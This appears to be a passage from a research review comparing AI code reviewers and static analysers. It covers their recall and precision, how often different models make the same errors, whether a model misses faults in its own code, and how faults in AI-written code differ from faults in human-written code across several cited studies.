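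Pereira and colleagues got much lower recall. Their best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of 174 known bugs in Python projects. Both models are older than Claude Opus 5, and these reviewers couldn't run code or search the repository. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8% of the bugs, although the judges rated an average of 78% of its comments useful. A team that chooses a reviewer by how much developers like its comments could therefore end up with one that misses almost every serious bug.

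When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across the six strongest models in Yang and colleagues' study, 95.6% of reviews opened the right file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The reviewers ran code in just 8% of their steps. Misleading text caused some of the misses. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both contained the claim that it worked.

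### Different models or different runs?

Some of the disagreement between AI reviewers may arise only because each one's comments vary from run to run. Such variation is rarely a problem with static analysers.

Zhang and colleagues built their list of problems partly from comments by six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Coder. Eighty experienced engineers checked the comments and accepted roughly half. Of the 1,145 confirmed problems that the models reported, 1,027 were reported by only one model, 107 by two and 11 by three. The models reported only 31 of the 391 problems that human reviewers had raised.

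Such low overlap among confirmed findings suggests, by the logic of capture-recapture, that many problems remain undetected. But the models agreed more when Zhang and colleagues tested them on the finished list. Given only the diff and description, five of the models each found between 27% and 47% of the 1,505 problems. These shares add up to 182%, so at least a fifth of the problems, or about 300, must have been found by two or more models. When the researchers were building the list, only 118 had been. One likely reason is that they started from only about 11 different comments per pull request from all six models together, which gave the models few chances to report the same problem.

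Another benchmark, *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), compares the overlap between different models with the overlap between repeated runs of one model. It uses 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Half needed changes, about 950 in total, and the other half needed none. The best combination of review tool and model, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of the required changes with a precision of 17%. Only 36 of the required changes were found by every model compared. When one model reviewed the pull requests five times, it found only 27 of the required changes in all five runs.

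Low overlap between two models is therefore not proof that they notice different things. Much of it may be sampling noise, the same variation that makes a model disagree with itself. (The 36 and the 27 don't show that different models agree more than repeated runs do, because the number of findings common to all reviews shrinks as more reviews are compared.)

The model finds some problems reliably and others only now and then, as Littlewood and colleagues' difficulty function would predict. The five runs had 27 of the 950 required changes in common, but would have had only about one in common if each had found a random quarter of them (950 × 0.25⁵).

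A team can separate the two effects by running each of its reviewers several times. If the findings of two models with similar recall overlap about as much as those from two runs of either model, adding the second model helps little more than running the first again. If the findings overlap much less, the models probably find different kinds of fault.

### What merging several reviews gains

A reviewer that misses a fault by chance may find it on another run. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each pull request up to ten times, then combine the reviews into one, keeping only the points it judged valid. With ten reviews, recall rose from 14% to 30%, and F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.15 to 0.22. These figures imply that precision stayed at about 17%. The gains levelled off after five reviews.

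This is evidence against the warning from static analysis. In the example with three independent checkers, each added checker's new findings contained a smaller share of real faults. Here, the extra findings were about as likely to be real as the original ones. The combining step probably explains much of the difference, because it filters the pooled findings from all the reviews.

At 17% precision, developers still have to read many false alarms. By the benchmark's count, these rose from about 0.65 to 1.4 per pull request, at about the same rate as the real findings. Some were probably valid, because the benchmark counts a comment as wrong unless it matches a change the human reviewers asked for. In Zhang and colleagues' study, engineers confirmed 1,114 problems that human reviewers had not mentioned, nearly three for each one the reviewers had mentioned.

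Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old and fairly weak, and a stronger model gained less. Yang and colleagues tried several ways to improve GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The table averages their results for bugs found before and after merging.

| Method | Known bugs in the top five findings | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| One review, with a prompt asking for more findings | 63% | 4.6 | $1.59 |
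| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined | 61% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined | 62% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 60% | 3.4 | $6.24 |

Combining three reviews by different models worked no better than combining three by the same model. The one-point difference could easily be chance, but the result does not support the idea that a mix of models works better. The mix used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 4.8 alone found 58% of the bugs for about $1.76. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for more findings did at least as well as any of the combinations, at a fraction of the cost. However, it also gave the developer more to read, and the benchmark cannot measure how many of the extra findings were wrong.

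In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a tool that gave a language model static analysers' raw reports along with the code was less precise than a simple prompt without the reports. The tool averaged 6.4 comments per pull request, compared with 2.1 for the simple prompt, and its precision was 3%, compared with 9%. Overall recall was 20% for both. The reports did help with problems in how the code behaves, raising recall from 25% to 31%, but precision on those problems fell by half. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the reports need careful processing before they reach the model.

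## Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes as each other and as the model that wrote the code?

Different teams write the rules for different static analysers, so two analysers may miss different faults because their developers thought of different cases. AI companies train their language models on much of the same public text and code, with similar methods. If the models make the same mistakes as a result, a second AI reviewer adds less than a second analyser would, even if it comes from another company. Agreement between the two AI reviewers is then weak evidence that they are right.

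A further risk with AI-written code is that the reviewer may share the misunderstanding that caused the fault. If two models have learned the same wrong rule about leap years, one can write the mistake and the other can approve it.

### How to measure shared error

Accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which allows for this. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. For two models with 50% accuracy, the expected match is 50%. The measure is

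error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

Error consistency is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that are always right and wrong on the same questions. If both models are right or both are wrong on 91% of questions, it is 0.5 for the two accurate models and 0.82 for the two weak ones. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts them as a disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

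Other studies use the ordinary correlation between errors. If two reviewers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the faults and both miss a share *b*, then

correlation = (*b* − *m*₁*m*₂) / √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

In the earlier example with a shared blind spot, each checker missed half of the faults and any two of them both missed 41.7%, which gives a correlation of 0.67. The average correlation *ρ* also shows roughly how many independent reviewers a group of *n* is worth:

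effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

At 0.67, three checkers are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.5.

### Shared errors across developers

The largest survey is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

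Two models can easily match more often than random picking would predict, because good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers. A mistake in the answer key also makes two correct models look as if they share an error. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often they fail together, which matters more for missed faults. Still, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

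Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after allowing for chance. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain the trend.

A majority vote is much less reliable when the voters make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% expected if their errors were independent. The nine were unanimous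 on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. However, the study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
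|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 of 10 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 93% |
| Six strong models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 | 92% |

GPT, Claude and Grok, the three strong models from different companies, made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding small models doubled the effective number of independent models, but the larger group's vote was slightly less accurate than the vote of those three alone.

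The 0.56 may be too high. Each of the three strong models disagreed with the reference answer on only about 8% of the pairs, so a few wrong reference answers would make up a large share of the errors the models appear to have in common. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes had little effect on the correlation among the small models, but labelling mistakes matter more when the judges make few errors of their own.

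Using a reviewer with a different design may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch studied models that grade work by giving a probability for each permitted answer, without writing text. The language models' verdicts repeated the most confident errors of one such model, Jev, 96% of the time, compared with 50% if the errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Here too, the models may all have missed an unwritten convention that the human graders followed.

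In all of these studies, models choose among a few fixed answers. A code reviewer has to search for a fault that may be anywhere in the code, so models can differ in more ways.

### Does a shared developer matter?

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models.

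The conflict is smaller than it sounds. With accuracy held constant, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and by 2.2 on Helm, but had no significant effect when models rated how well CVs fit job descriptions. Accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer on Helm, where the rate was 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Hossain and colleagues tested only three models, all from one company, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from 0.32 to 0.51, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on Helm.

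The different tasks may explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Among the small models in Hossain and colleagues' study, judges from the same model family were 0.08 less correlated than judges from different families on one set of answers, and 0.19 more correlated on another. But Kim and colleagues also used older models and a different measure, and neither study tested its models on the other's task, so the cause is uncertain. Either way, sharing a developer seems to matter less than the general resemblance among strong models.

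### Do models go easy on their own code?

A model that judges answers by its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company. Goel and colleagues found that judges also overrated any model whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

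Studies disagree about whether models also favour their own work when they compare two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that models from all four families it tested preferred answers from their own family. On short Python programs, *Style, Not Self* (2026) found little such bias. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini, a neutral judge, also chose Claude's 63% of the time. Much of the gap came from a preference for code with a written description. After the researchers removed differences in style, no self-preference was statistically significant. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

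A reviewer that doesn't favour its own code can still miss its own mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that it will, and cites an experiment in which one AI agent wrote chip designs and a second revised them. The second agent accepted the first one's errors, which the researchers attributed to the agents' common training. As further support, the paper cites a finding that tests written by language models concentrate on the kinds of error that models make and neglect the more varied errors of human programmers. But such tests could suit AI-written code rather well.

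### Two reviews by one model or by two

Direct tests of review give a more mixed picture. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 code samples and concludes that they largely detect the same bugs. All five found something in 55 samples and none found anything in 19, but models that found something in the same sample may have found different bugs. The study also combined Claude Haiku 4.5's findings with those of each of the other models and reports that recall fell from 29% to 20–23%. Adding findings cannot lower recall, so the precision and recall columns were probably swapped. If so, adding a second model raised recall from 49% to 63–69% and cut precision from 29% to 20–23%. That would mean the second model found many new bugs, contrary to the study's conclusion, but also raised many more false alarms.

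Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a more detailed experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. In 900 sessions, Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work under ten sets of conditions. The main comparison used Claude in a fresh session that did not include the conversation in which it wrote the work.

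| Two reviews | Planted errors matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 (29 of the 30 items) | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 (the same 29 items) | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair did significantly better than two Claude reviews. But GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer in this comparison, and a single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. The mixed pair's lead of 4.1 percentage points over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the gain could therefore have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models.

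The errors found in two sessions with the same model had a Jaccard similarity of 52% to 62%, compared with 37% to 46% for Claude and the outside models. That is more difference than ordinary variation between runs would produce, although reviewers that find different numbers of errors also overlap less. The two models' reviews were still not independent. Claude alone matched 56 errors, so independent reviews would together have matched about 96, but the actual total was 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total to only 87.

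On the code samples, Claude's reviews of its own work scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's reviews, with an F1 of 0.41 against 0.37. GPT-5.4's advantage was in the tutorials, where it scored 0.42 and Claude scored 0.25. The experiment therefore gives no sign that Claude was especially bad at reviewing its own code, though ten samples are too few to settle the matter. Claude also planted the errors on request, so the experiment does not test whether a model overlooks mistakes it made unintentionally.

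The records have serious weaknesses. Song, the study's only author, excluded one run of 30 sessions because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Another 14 sessions failed and are left out. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against. The three Claude runs used in the main comparison matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends heavily on which runs are paired. Across all the runs, mixed pairs matched 45% to 57% of the errors and Claude pairs matched 30% to 43%. A program did the matching, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared keywords with Korean text, which may have disadvantaged Claude because many of its reviews were in English.

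Song also analysed older data on errors in language models' answers. In that data, a mixed pair did not find clearly more errors than two reviews by the model that had written the answers (the difference was 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2).

### When Claude and Codex review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that the models made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running the code and produced a final version of each, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

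| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so most of them did not come from a lasting blind spot. Claude fixed only three of its own ten failures. Codex also fixed only three of those ten, so changing the vendor did not increase the number of fixes, and Codex broke 13 programs that had worked.

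Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing. It took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for Codex, and left fewer errors to find. They also point to the gap in ability, since a stronger reviewer can help a weaker writer more than the reverse. The instructions made matters worse by requiring the reviewer to return a complete program every time, whereas a reviewer that only comments could not have broken anything by itself. At least one failure was trivial, caused by a formatting mark around the program that the evaluator could not read. The study therefore shows that self-review can work, but it provides little evidence of how often writer and reviewer share a misunderstanding.

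### Auditors from the same vendor

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tests a product that requires the reviewing model to come from a different vendor than the model that wrote the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions. Dong selected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Each of the three reviewers compared here read every function eight times and flagged it if any reading found a problem serious enough to block the code.

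GPT-5.6 Terra, the outside reviewer, flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the writer but from the same vendor, flagged 3.6%, which is 26.4 percentage points lower. This looks like strong evidence for changing the vendor, but Sonnet also flagged only 3.3% of the correct functions, compared with 16.0% for GPT. When Dong counted findings of any severity, the order reversed:

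| Reviewer and rule | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blocking findings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocking findings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet reported problems in more of the faulty functions but seldom rated them as serious. The settings also differed. The product ran Claude at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly the same each time, so repeated readings added little. After one reading, the gap in blocking findings was 10.1 points instead of 26.4.

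Dong also had Haiku review its own code. The share of faulty functions it flagged was 12.7 percentage points lower than GPT's. On scientific code with a clear task description, GPT flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones, while Haiku flagged about 26% and 18%, so GPT was much better at distinguishing good code from bad. But Haiku is a small model, so its poor result could reflect weak reviewing in general as easily as a particular tendency to miss its own mistakes.

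### How much independence a different vendor adds

We can use the correlation formula to compare AI models with the static analysers from earlier studies. The table gives correlations calculated from the published counts for the analysers and Song's two reviewers, along with the averages that Kohli and Hossain et al. report for their judges.

| Checkers and task | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| phpSAFE and RIPS, SQL injection in WordPress plugins | −0.36 |
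| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, planted errors | 0.31 |
| Checker Framework and Eradicate, real missing-object bugs | 0.39 |
| Nine judges from seven developers, sentence pairs | 0.39 |
| SonarQube and SpotBugs, artificial missing-object bugs | 0.56 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, choosing the better answer | 0.56 |

The tasks are too different for an exact ranking, and the incomplete list of plugin flaws lowers the first figure. Even so, AI models do not appear to share more errors than analysers that look for the same kind of fault. But analysers can specialise, as phpSAFE and RIPS do, while two general-purpose AI reviewers both look for every kind of fault, even if they come from different vendors.

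A correlated second reviewer is still useful. In the earlier example of independent checkers, the second caught 25 of the 50 faults the first missed. At a correlation of 0.31 it would have caught about 17, and at 0.56 about 11. But a second run of the same model may provide much of that benefit. In Song's experiment, replacing one of two GPT-5.4 reviews with a Claude review caught six more of the 145 errors, with a confidence interval from three fewer to 15 more. Using a reviewer from a different vendor probably adds some independence, but on present evidence the reviewer's ability matters more.

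Some shared misses have little to do with training. In Dong's study, six different reviewers missed 32 of the 110 faulty functions in all 40 readings. Two AI models rated these cases and agreed that in 25 of them the written task did not make clear what the hidden tests required, so a model from another vendor would have had the same incomplete instructions.

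## Does AI-written code have different faults, and do existing checkers find them?

Most precision and recall figures for static analysers come from human-written code and may not apply to AI-written code. These figures are averages over many kinds of fault, so they change when the mix of faults changes, even if the tool stays the same. They also depend on coding style, because a rule that matches one way of writing something may not match another.

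### How precision can fall when the rules stay the same

Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyser has two rules. One detects 80% of missing error checks. The other detects 20% of command injection faults, which let an attacker's input end up in a command to the operating system. Each rule also wrongly flags 1% of the functions that don't have the fault it targets. The analyser examines 10,000 human-written functions and 10,000 AI-written ones. Each set contains 400 faults, but the proportions of the two types are reversed.

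| | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing error checks | 300 | 100 |
| Command injections | 100 | 300 |
| Real findings | 240 + 20 = 260 | 80 + 60 = 140 |
| False alarms | 97 + 99 = 196 | 99 + 97 = 196 |
| Precision | 57% | 42% |
| Recall | 65% | 35% |

Each rule works exactly as well on both sets, yet precision and recall are both much lower on the AI-written code. In general, if *pᵢ* is the share of functions with fault *i*, and the rule for that fault has recall *rᵢ* and false positive rate *fᵢ*, then

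precision = Σ *pᵢrᵢ* / Σ [*pᵢrᵢ* + *fᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]

recall = Σ *pᵢrᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*.

If AI-written code had more of the faults that the analyser finds easily, both figures would rise instead.

The example also shows why it is risky to compare code by counting findings. The analyser reports 456 findings in the human-written code and 336 in the AI-written code. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that the AI-written code had 26% fewer faults, although each set has 400.

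A model's coding style affects *rᵢ* and *fᵢ* themselves. In the earlier shop website example, the analyser gave a false alarm because it did not recognise the developers' own `clean` function. A model that always used the standard function would not cause that false alarm. But the PMD rule that recognised `42` but not `(42)` would fail far more often on code from a model that habitually added the brackets.

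### Half a million functions, then more

The largest comparisons suggest that AI-written and human-written code differ in both style and mix of faults. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared each of 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with versions that GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from its description. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reused this material, so the two studies are not independent. It added 280,518 C functions, for a total of 787,562, and for C it replaced GPT-3.5 with the newer OpenAI model gpt-oss-20B.

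The AI versions are about half as long. Human-written functions average 12.8 lines in Python, 14.1 in Java and 26.4 in C, while the AI-written ones average 6.6, 7.8 and 11.4. The AI versions also have 55% to 61% as many independent paths through the code. Improta and colleagues think the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and checks on input. The models were also at a disadvantage because they were given only a short description and the function's first line, while the human authors knew the rest of the project.

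AI-written code is also more repetitive. To measure this, the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict each word or symbol in an author's code from the ones before it. When they replaced names and values with placeholders, human code was the hardest to predict in all three languages. Human Python took about 0.95 bits per symbol, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the AI-written Python. Without the placeholders, GPT-3.5's Python was harder to predict than human Python, but only because its names were more varied.

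If a model writes the same faulty pattern thousands of times, a single rule determines whether a checker finds nearly all the copies or none. Unused parameters are a harmless example. Human-written C had 17,435 of them, compared with 22,567 for gpt-oss, 52,932 for Qwen and 87,606 for DeepSeek. The study's design probably explains part of the difference, because the models had to keep the human author's parameter list even if their shorter version did not need all of it.

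The researchers looked for defects with Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C, leaving out the rules on style and documentation. They looked for security problems with Semgrep. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

| Type of finding | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
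| Defects, Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Defects, C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Security, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The number of functions with defect findings varies more among the models than between the models and people. Qwen had the most such functions in Python and the fewest in Java. The kinds of defect differ more consistently between human-written and AI-written code. In human-written Java, the most frequent findings were about complicated control flow, while the models' code more often had unused parameters and leftover debugging messages.

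In Python and Java, every model wrote more functions with security findings than the human authors did. The mix of findings in Python resembles the invented example. Semgrep reported fewer failures to check for unusual conditions in GPT-3.5's code than in the human code (1,539 against 13,157), but more command injections (13,419 against 2,243). In Java, the models' code more often wrote sensitive information to log files, with 30,031 findings for DeepSeek and 3,736 for the human authors.

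In C, human code had the most findings that Semgrep rated as severe, with 13,565, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. Most of the difference comes from buffer overflows. But the human functions are much longer. Dividing by average length gives roughly 1.8 severe findings per thousand lines of human code, 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Counts per function are a fairer comparison than counts per line unless the shorter functions leave out part of the job, and we can't tell whether they do because the study did not test whether the code worked.

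### Findings are not faults

Both studies measure faults with static analysers, so the analysers' errors affect their results. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms don't affect the comparison, because each rule's false positive rate applies equally to human and AI-written code and cancels out. This is true for a single rule if it makes errors equally often on both kinds of code, but not for totals over several rules, because faults that a tool finds easily count for more than those it usually misses, as the invented example shows.

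Some rules also do not work equally well on human-written and AI-written code. Pylint warns when code uses part of an object whose name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal. Experienced developers often do this on purpose. The rule produced 202,259 findings in the human-written Python, 47% of the total, but only 7,108 in GPT-3.5's. Human code has more findings than DeepSeek's when the rule is included (429,247 against 319,643), but fewer when it is left out (about 227,000 against at least 306,000).

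Code that an analyser can't read produces no findings. About 16% of Qwen's C functions were empty or invalid, which partly explains its low number of security findings. The researchers reviewed a random sample of findings and saw no rule that regularly raised false alarms, but they did not estimate any tool's precision.

### Four kinds of check on the same programs

Runtime tools give firmer evidence, because a sanitizer reports an error only after it has happened. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) checked VulBench-CPP, their collection of 8,918 C++ programs that solve 851 programming-contest tasks. Three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695. The researchers ran the tests that came with each task, first normally and then with sanitizers. They also ran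 two static analysers, Cppcheck and Clang-Tidy, and the bounded model checker ESBMC.

| Check | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 (1.52–3.03) |
| Cppcheck | 34–46% | 45% | 0.68 (0.57–0.81) |
| Clang-Tidy | 28–34% | 59% | – |
| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% | 0.75 (0.61–0.92) |

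The odds of a finding are the number of programs with one divided by the number without. The odds ratio divides the odds for AI-written programs by the odds for human-written ones, so a value above 1 means the AI-written programs were more likely to have a finding. All three ratios account for the similarity between programs that solve the same task. The sanitizers' ratio also accounts for how many tests each program passed, and Cppcheck's also accounts for program length.

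In the sanitizers' results, the odds of a fault were about twice as high in AI-written code, but Cppcheck and ESBMC gave the opposite result. Cppcheck's result is weak evidence about security, because most of its findings were about code quality and longer programs got more of them.

ESBMC checks for security faults, but it assumes that a program can receive any input. One of Gemma's programs reads a number *n* and calculates *n* − 1. ESBMC flagged it for arithmetic overflow because the result is too small to store if *n* is already the smallest number the program can hold. Contest tasks limit their inputs, so many such errors could never occur. Of the 2,058 programs that ESBMC flagged, 1,261 were flagged for arithmetic overflow.

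The sanitizer rates of 9.3% and 2.6% understate how often the sanitizers found errors in programs that ran, because they are shares of all programs that compiled. For 291 tasks there were no public tests, so the programs never ran and the sanitizers couldn't find anything in them. Among programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 15.5% of the AI-written ones and 4.3% of the human-written ones, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 4.1.

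The types of error differed too. Among programs that compiled, about five in every 100 AI-written ones had an integer overflow, compared with fewer than one in every 100 human-written ones. Writing past the end of a block of memory was ten times as common in the AI-written programs (2.4 per 100 against 0.24), but reading outside an array was more common in the human-written ones (1.2 per 100 against 0.8).

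### The order reverses among programs that pass their tests

Teams normally reject code that fails its tests, so the programs that pass matter most to them. The second row of this table is calculated by subtraction from the study's counts.

| Programs that ran tests | AI-written, flagged by sanitizers | Human-written, flagged by sanitizers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 14 of 764 (1.8%) | 27 of 748 (3.6%) |
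| Failed at least one | 600 of 3,203 (18.7%) | 16 of 247 (6.5%) |

Almost all the AI-written programs with a sanitizer error had also failed a test. If a team using these models had first discarded the programs that failed, the sanitizers would have found few further errors, and the remaining AI-written programs would have had fewer confirmed errors than the human-written ones.

This reversal rests on only 41 flagged programs, and the two groups are hard to compare. Only 19% of the AI-written programs passed all their tests, against 75% of the human-written ones, so the AI-written programs in the first row are a small and probably unusual selection. The overall comparison is uneven in the opposite direction, because the human programs were solutions the contests had already accepted, while the AI programs were first attempts.

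On 100 of the tasks, Mahmud and colleagues also tried prompts that included two clean human solutions to other tasks as examples. The share of programs with sanitizer errors fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

### One line that most human programs had in common

In the same study, coding style also affected whether a checker could read a program. Many contest programmers begin every program with a line that loads the whole C++ standard library, and ESBMC could not read any program that contained it. The line was in 84% of the human programs, 59% of Qwen's, 19% of Llama's and none of Gemma's. As a result, ESBMC at first failed to read 90% of the human programs but only 23% of Gemma's.

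A team that did not look into this could have mistaken the lack of warnings about human code for a sign of quality. Mahmud and colleagues replaced the line and made two other edits that did not change what the programs do, which cut the share of unreadable programs from 56.5% to 26.0%. ESBMC still reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, mostly because it often ran out of time. It reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs and between 33% and 39% of each model's, so the comparison still covers a larger share of the human programs than of the AI ones.

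### Low overlap for both kinds of author

Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. The two sets share 120 programs, a Jaccard similarity of 0.07. The similarity was 0.08 for AI-written programs and 0.03 for human-written ones, so the low overlap is not unique to AI-written code.

Only a minority of the disagreements are opposite verdicts. Of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, ESBMC could not decide 438. It passed the other 99, although the sanitizers had detected an error as the program ran. In one of these, a counter overflows after more than two billion loop iterations, but ESBMC examined only the first ten. Of the 1,160 programs that only ESBMC flagged, some have real faults that the tests did not trigger, and others fail only on inputs that the task rules out. The study did not establish how many belong to each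 group.

Agreement is not much better among the 2,162 programs that ESBMC could decide. ESBMC flagged 1,280 of them (59%), and 120 of the 219 that had a sanitizer error (55%). Its verdict therefore did not help predict whether the sanitizers would find an error. A voting rule that required ESBMC and the sanitizers to agree would have discarded more than four fifths of the confirmed errors.

### How accurate are analysers on AI-written code?

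To measure precision and recall, people have to check the code themselves. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, did this for 1,080 Python samples. GPT-4o wrote ten solutions to each of 108 tasks, criticising its own code and then improving it. Each task was meant to provoke one weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for that weakness and a second checked 108 of them, with almost perfect agreement. The reviewers found that 39% of the samples were vulnerable.

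| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Semgrep | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Both tools flag the sample | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Either tool flags the sample (calculated) | about 0.50 | 0.58 |

Running both tools under the union rule was hardly better than running Semgrep alone. Semgrep found about 227 of the 421 vulnerable samples, and CodeQL added roughly 17 more, along with about 30 false alarms. The correlation between their misses is about 0.5, similar to the correlation between analysers that look for the same fault in human-written code. With ten solutions per task, many of the samples probably contain the same mistake, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 1,080 independent samples.

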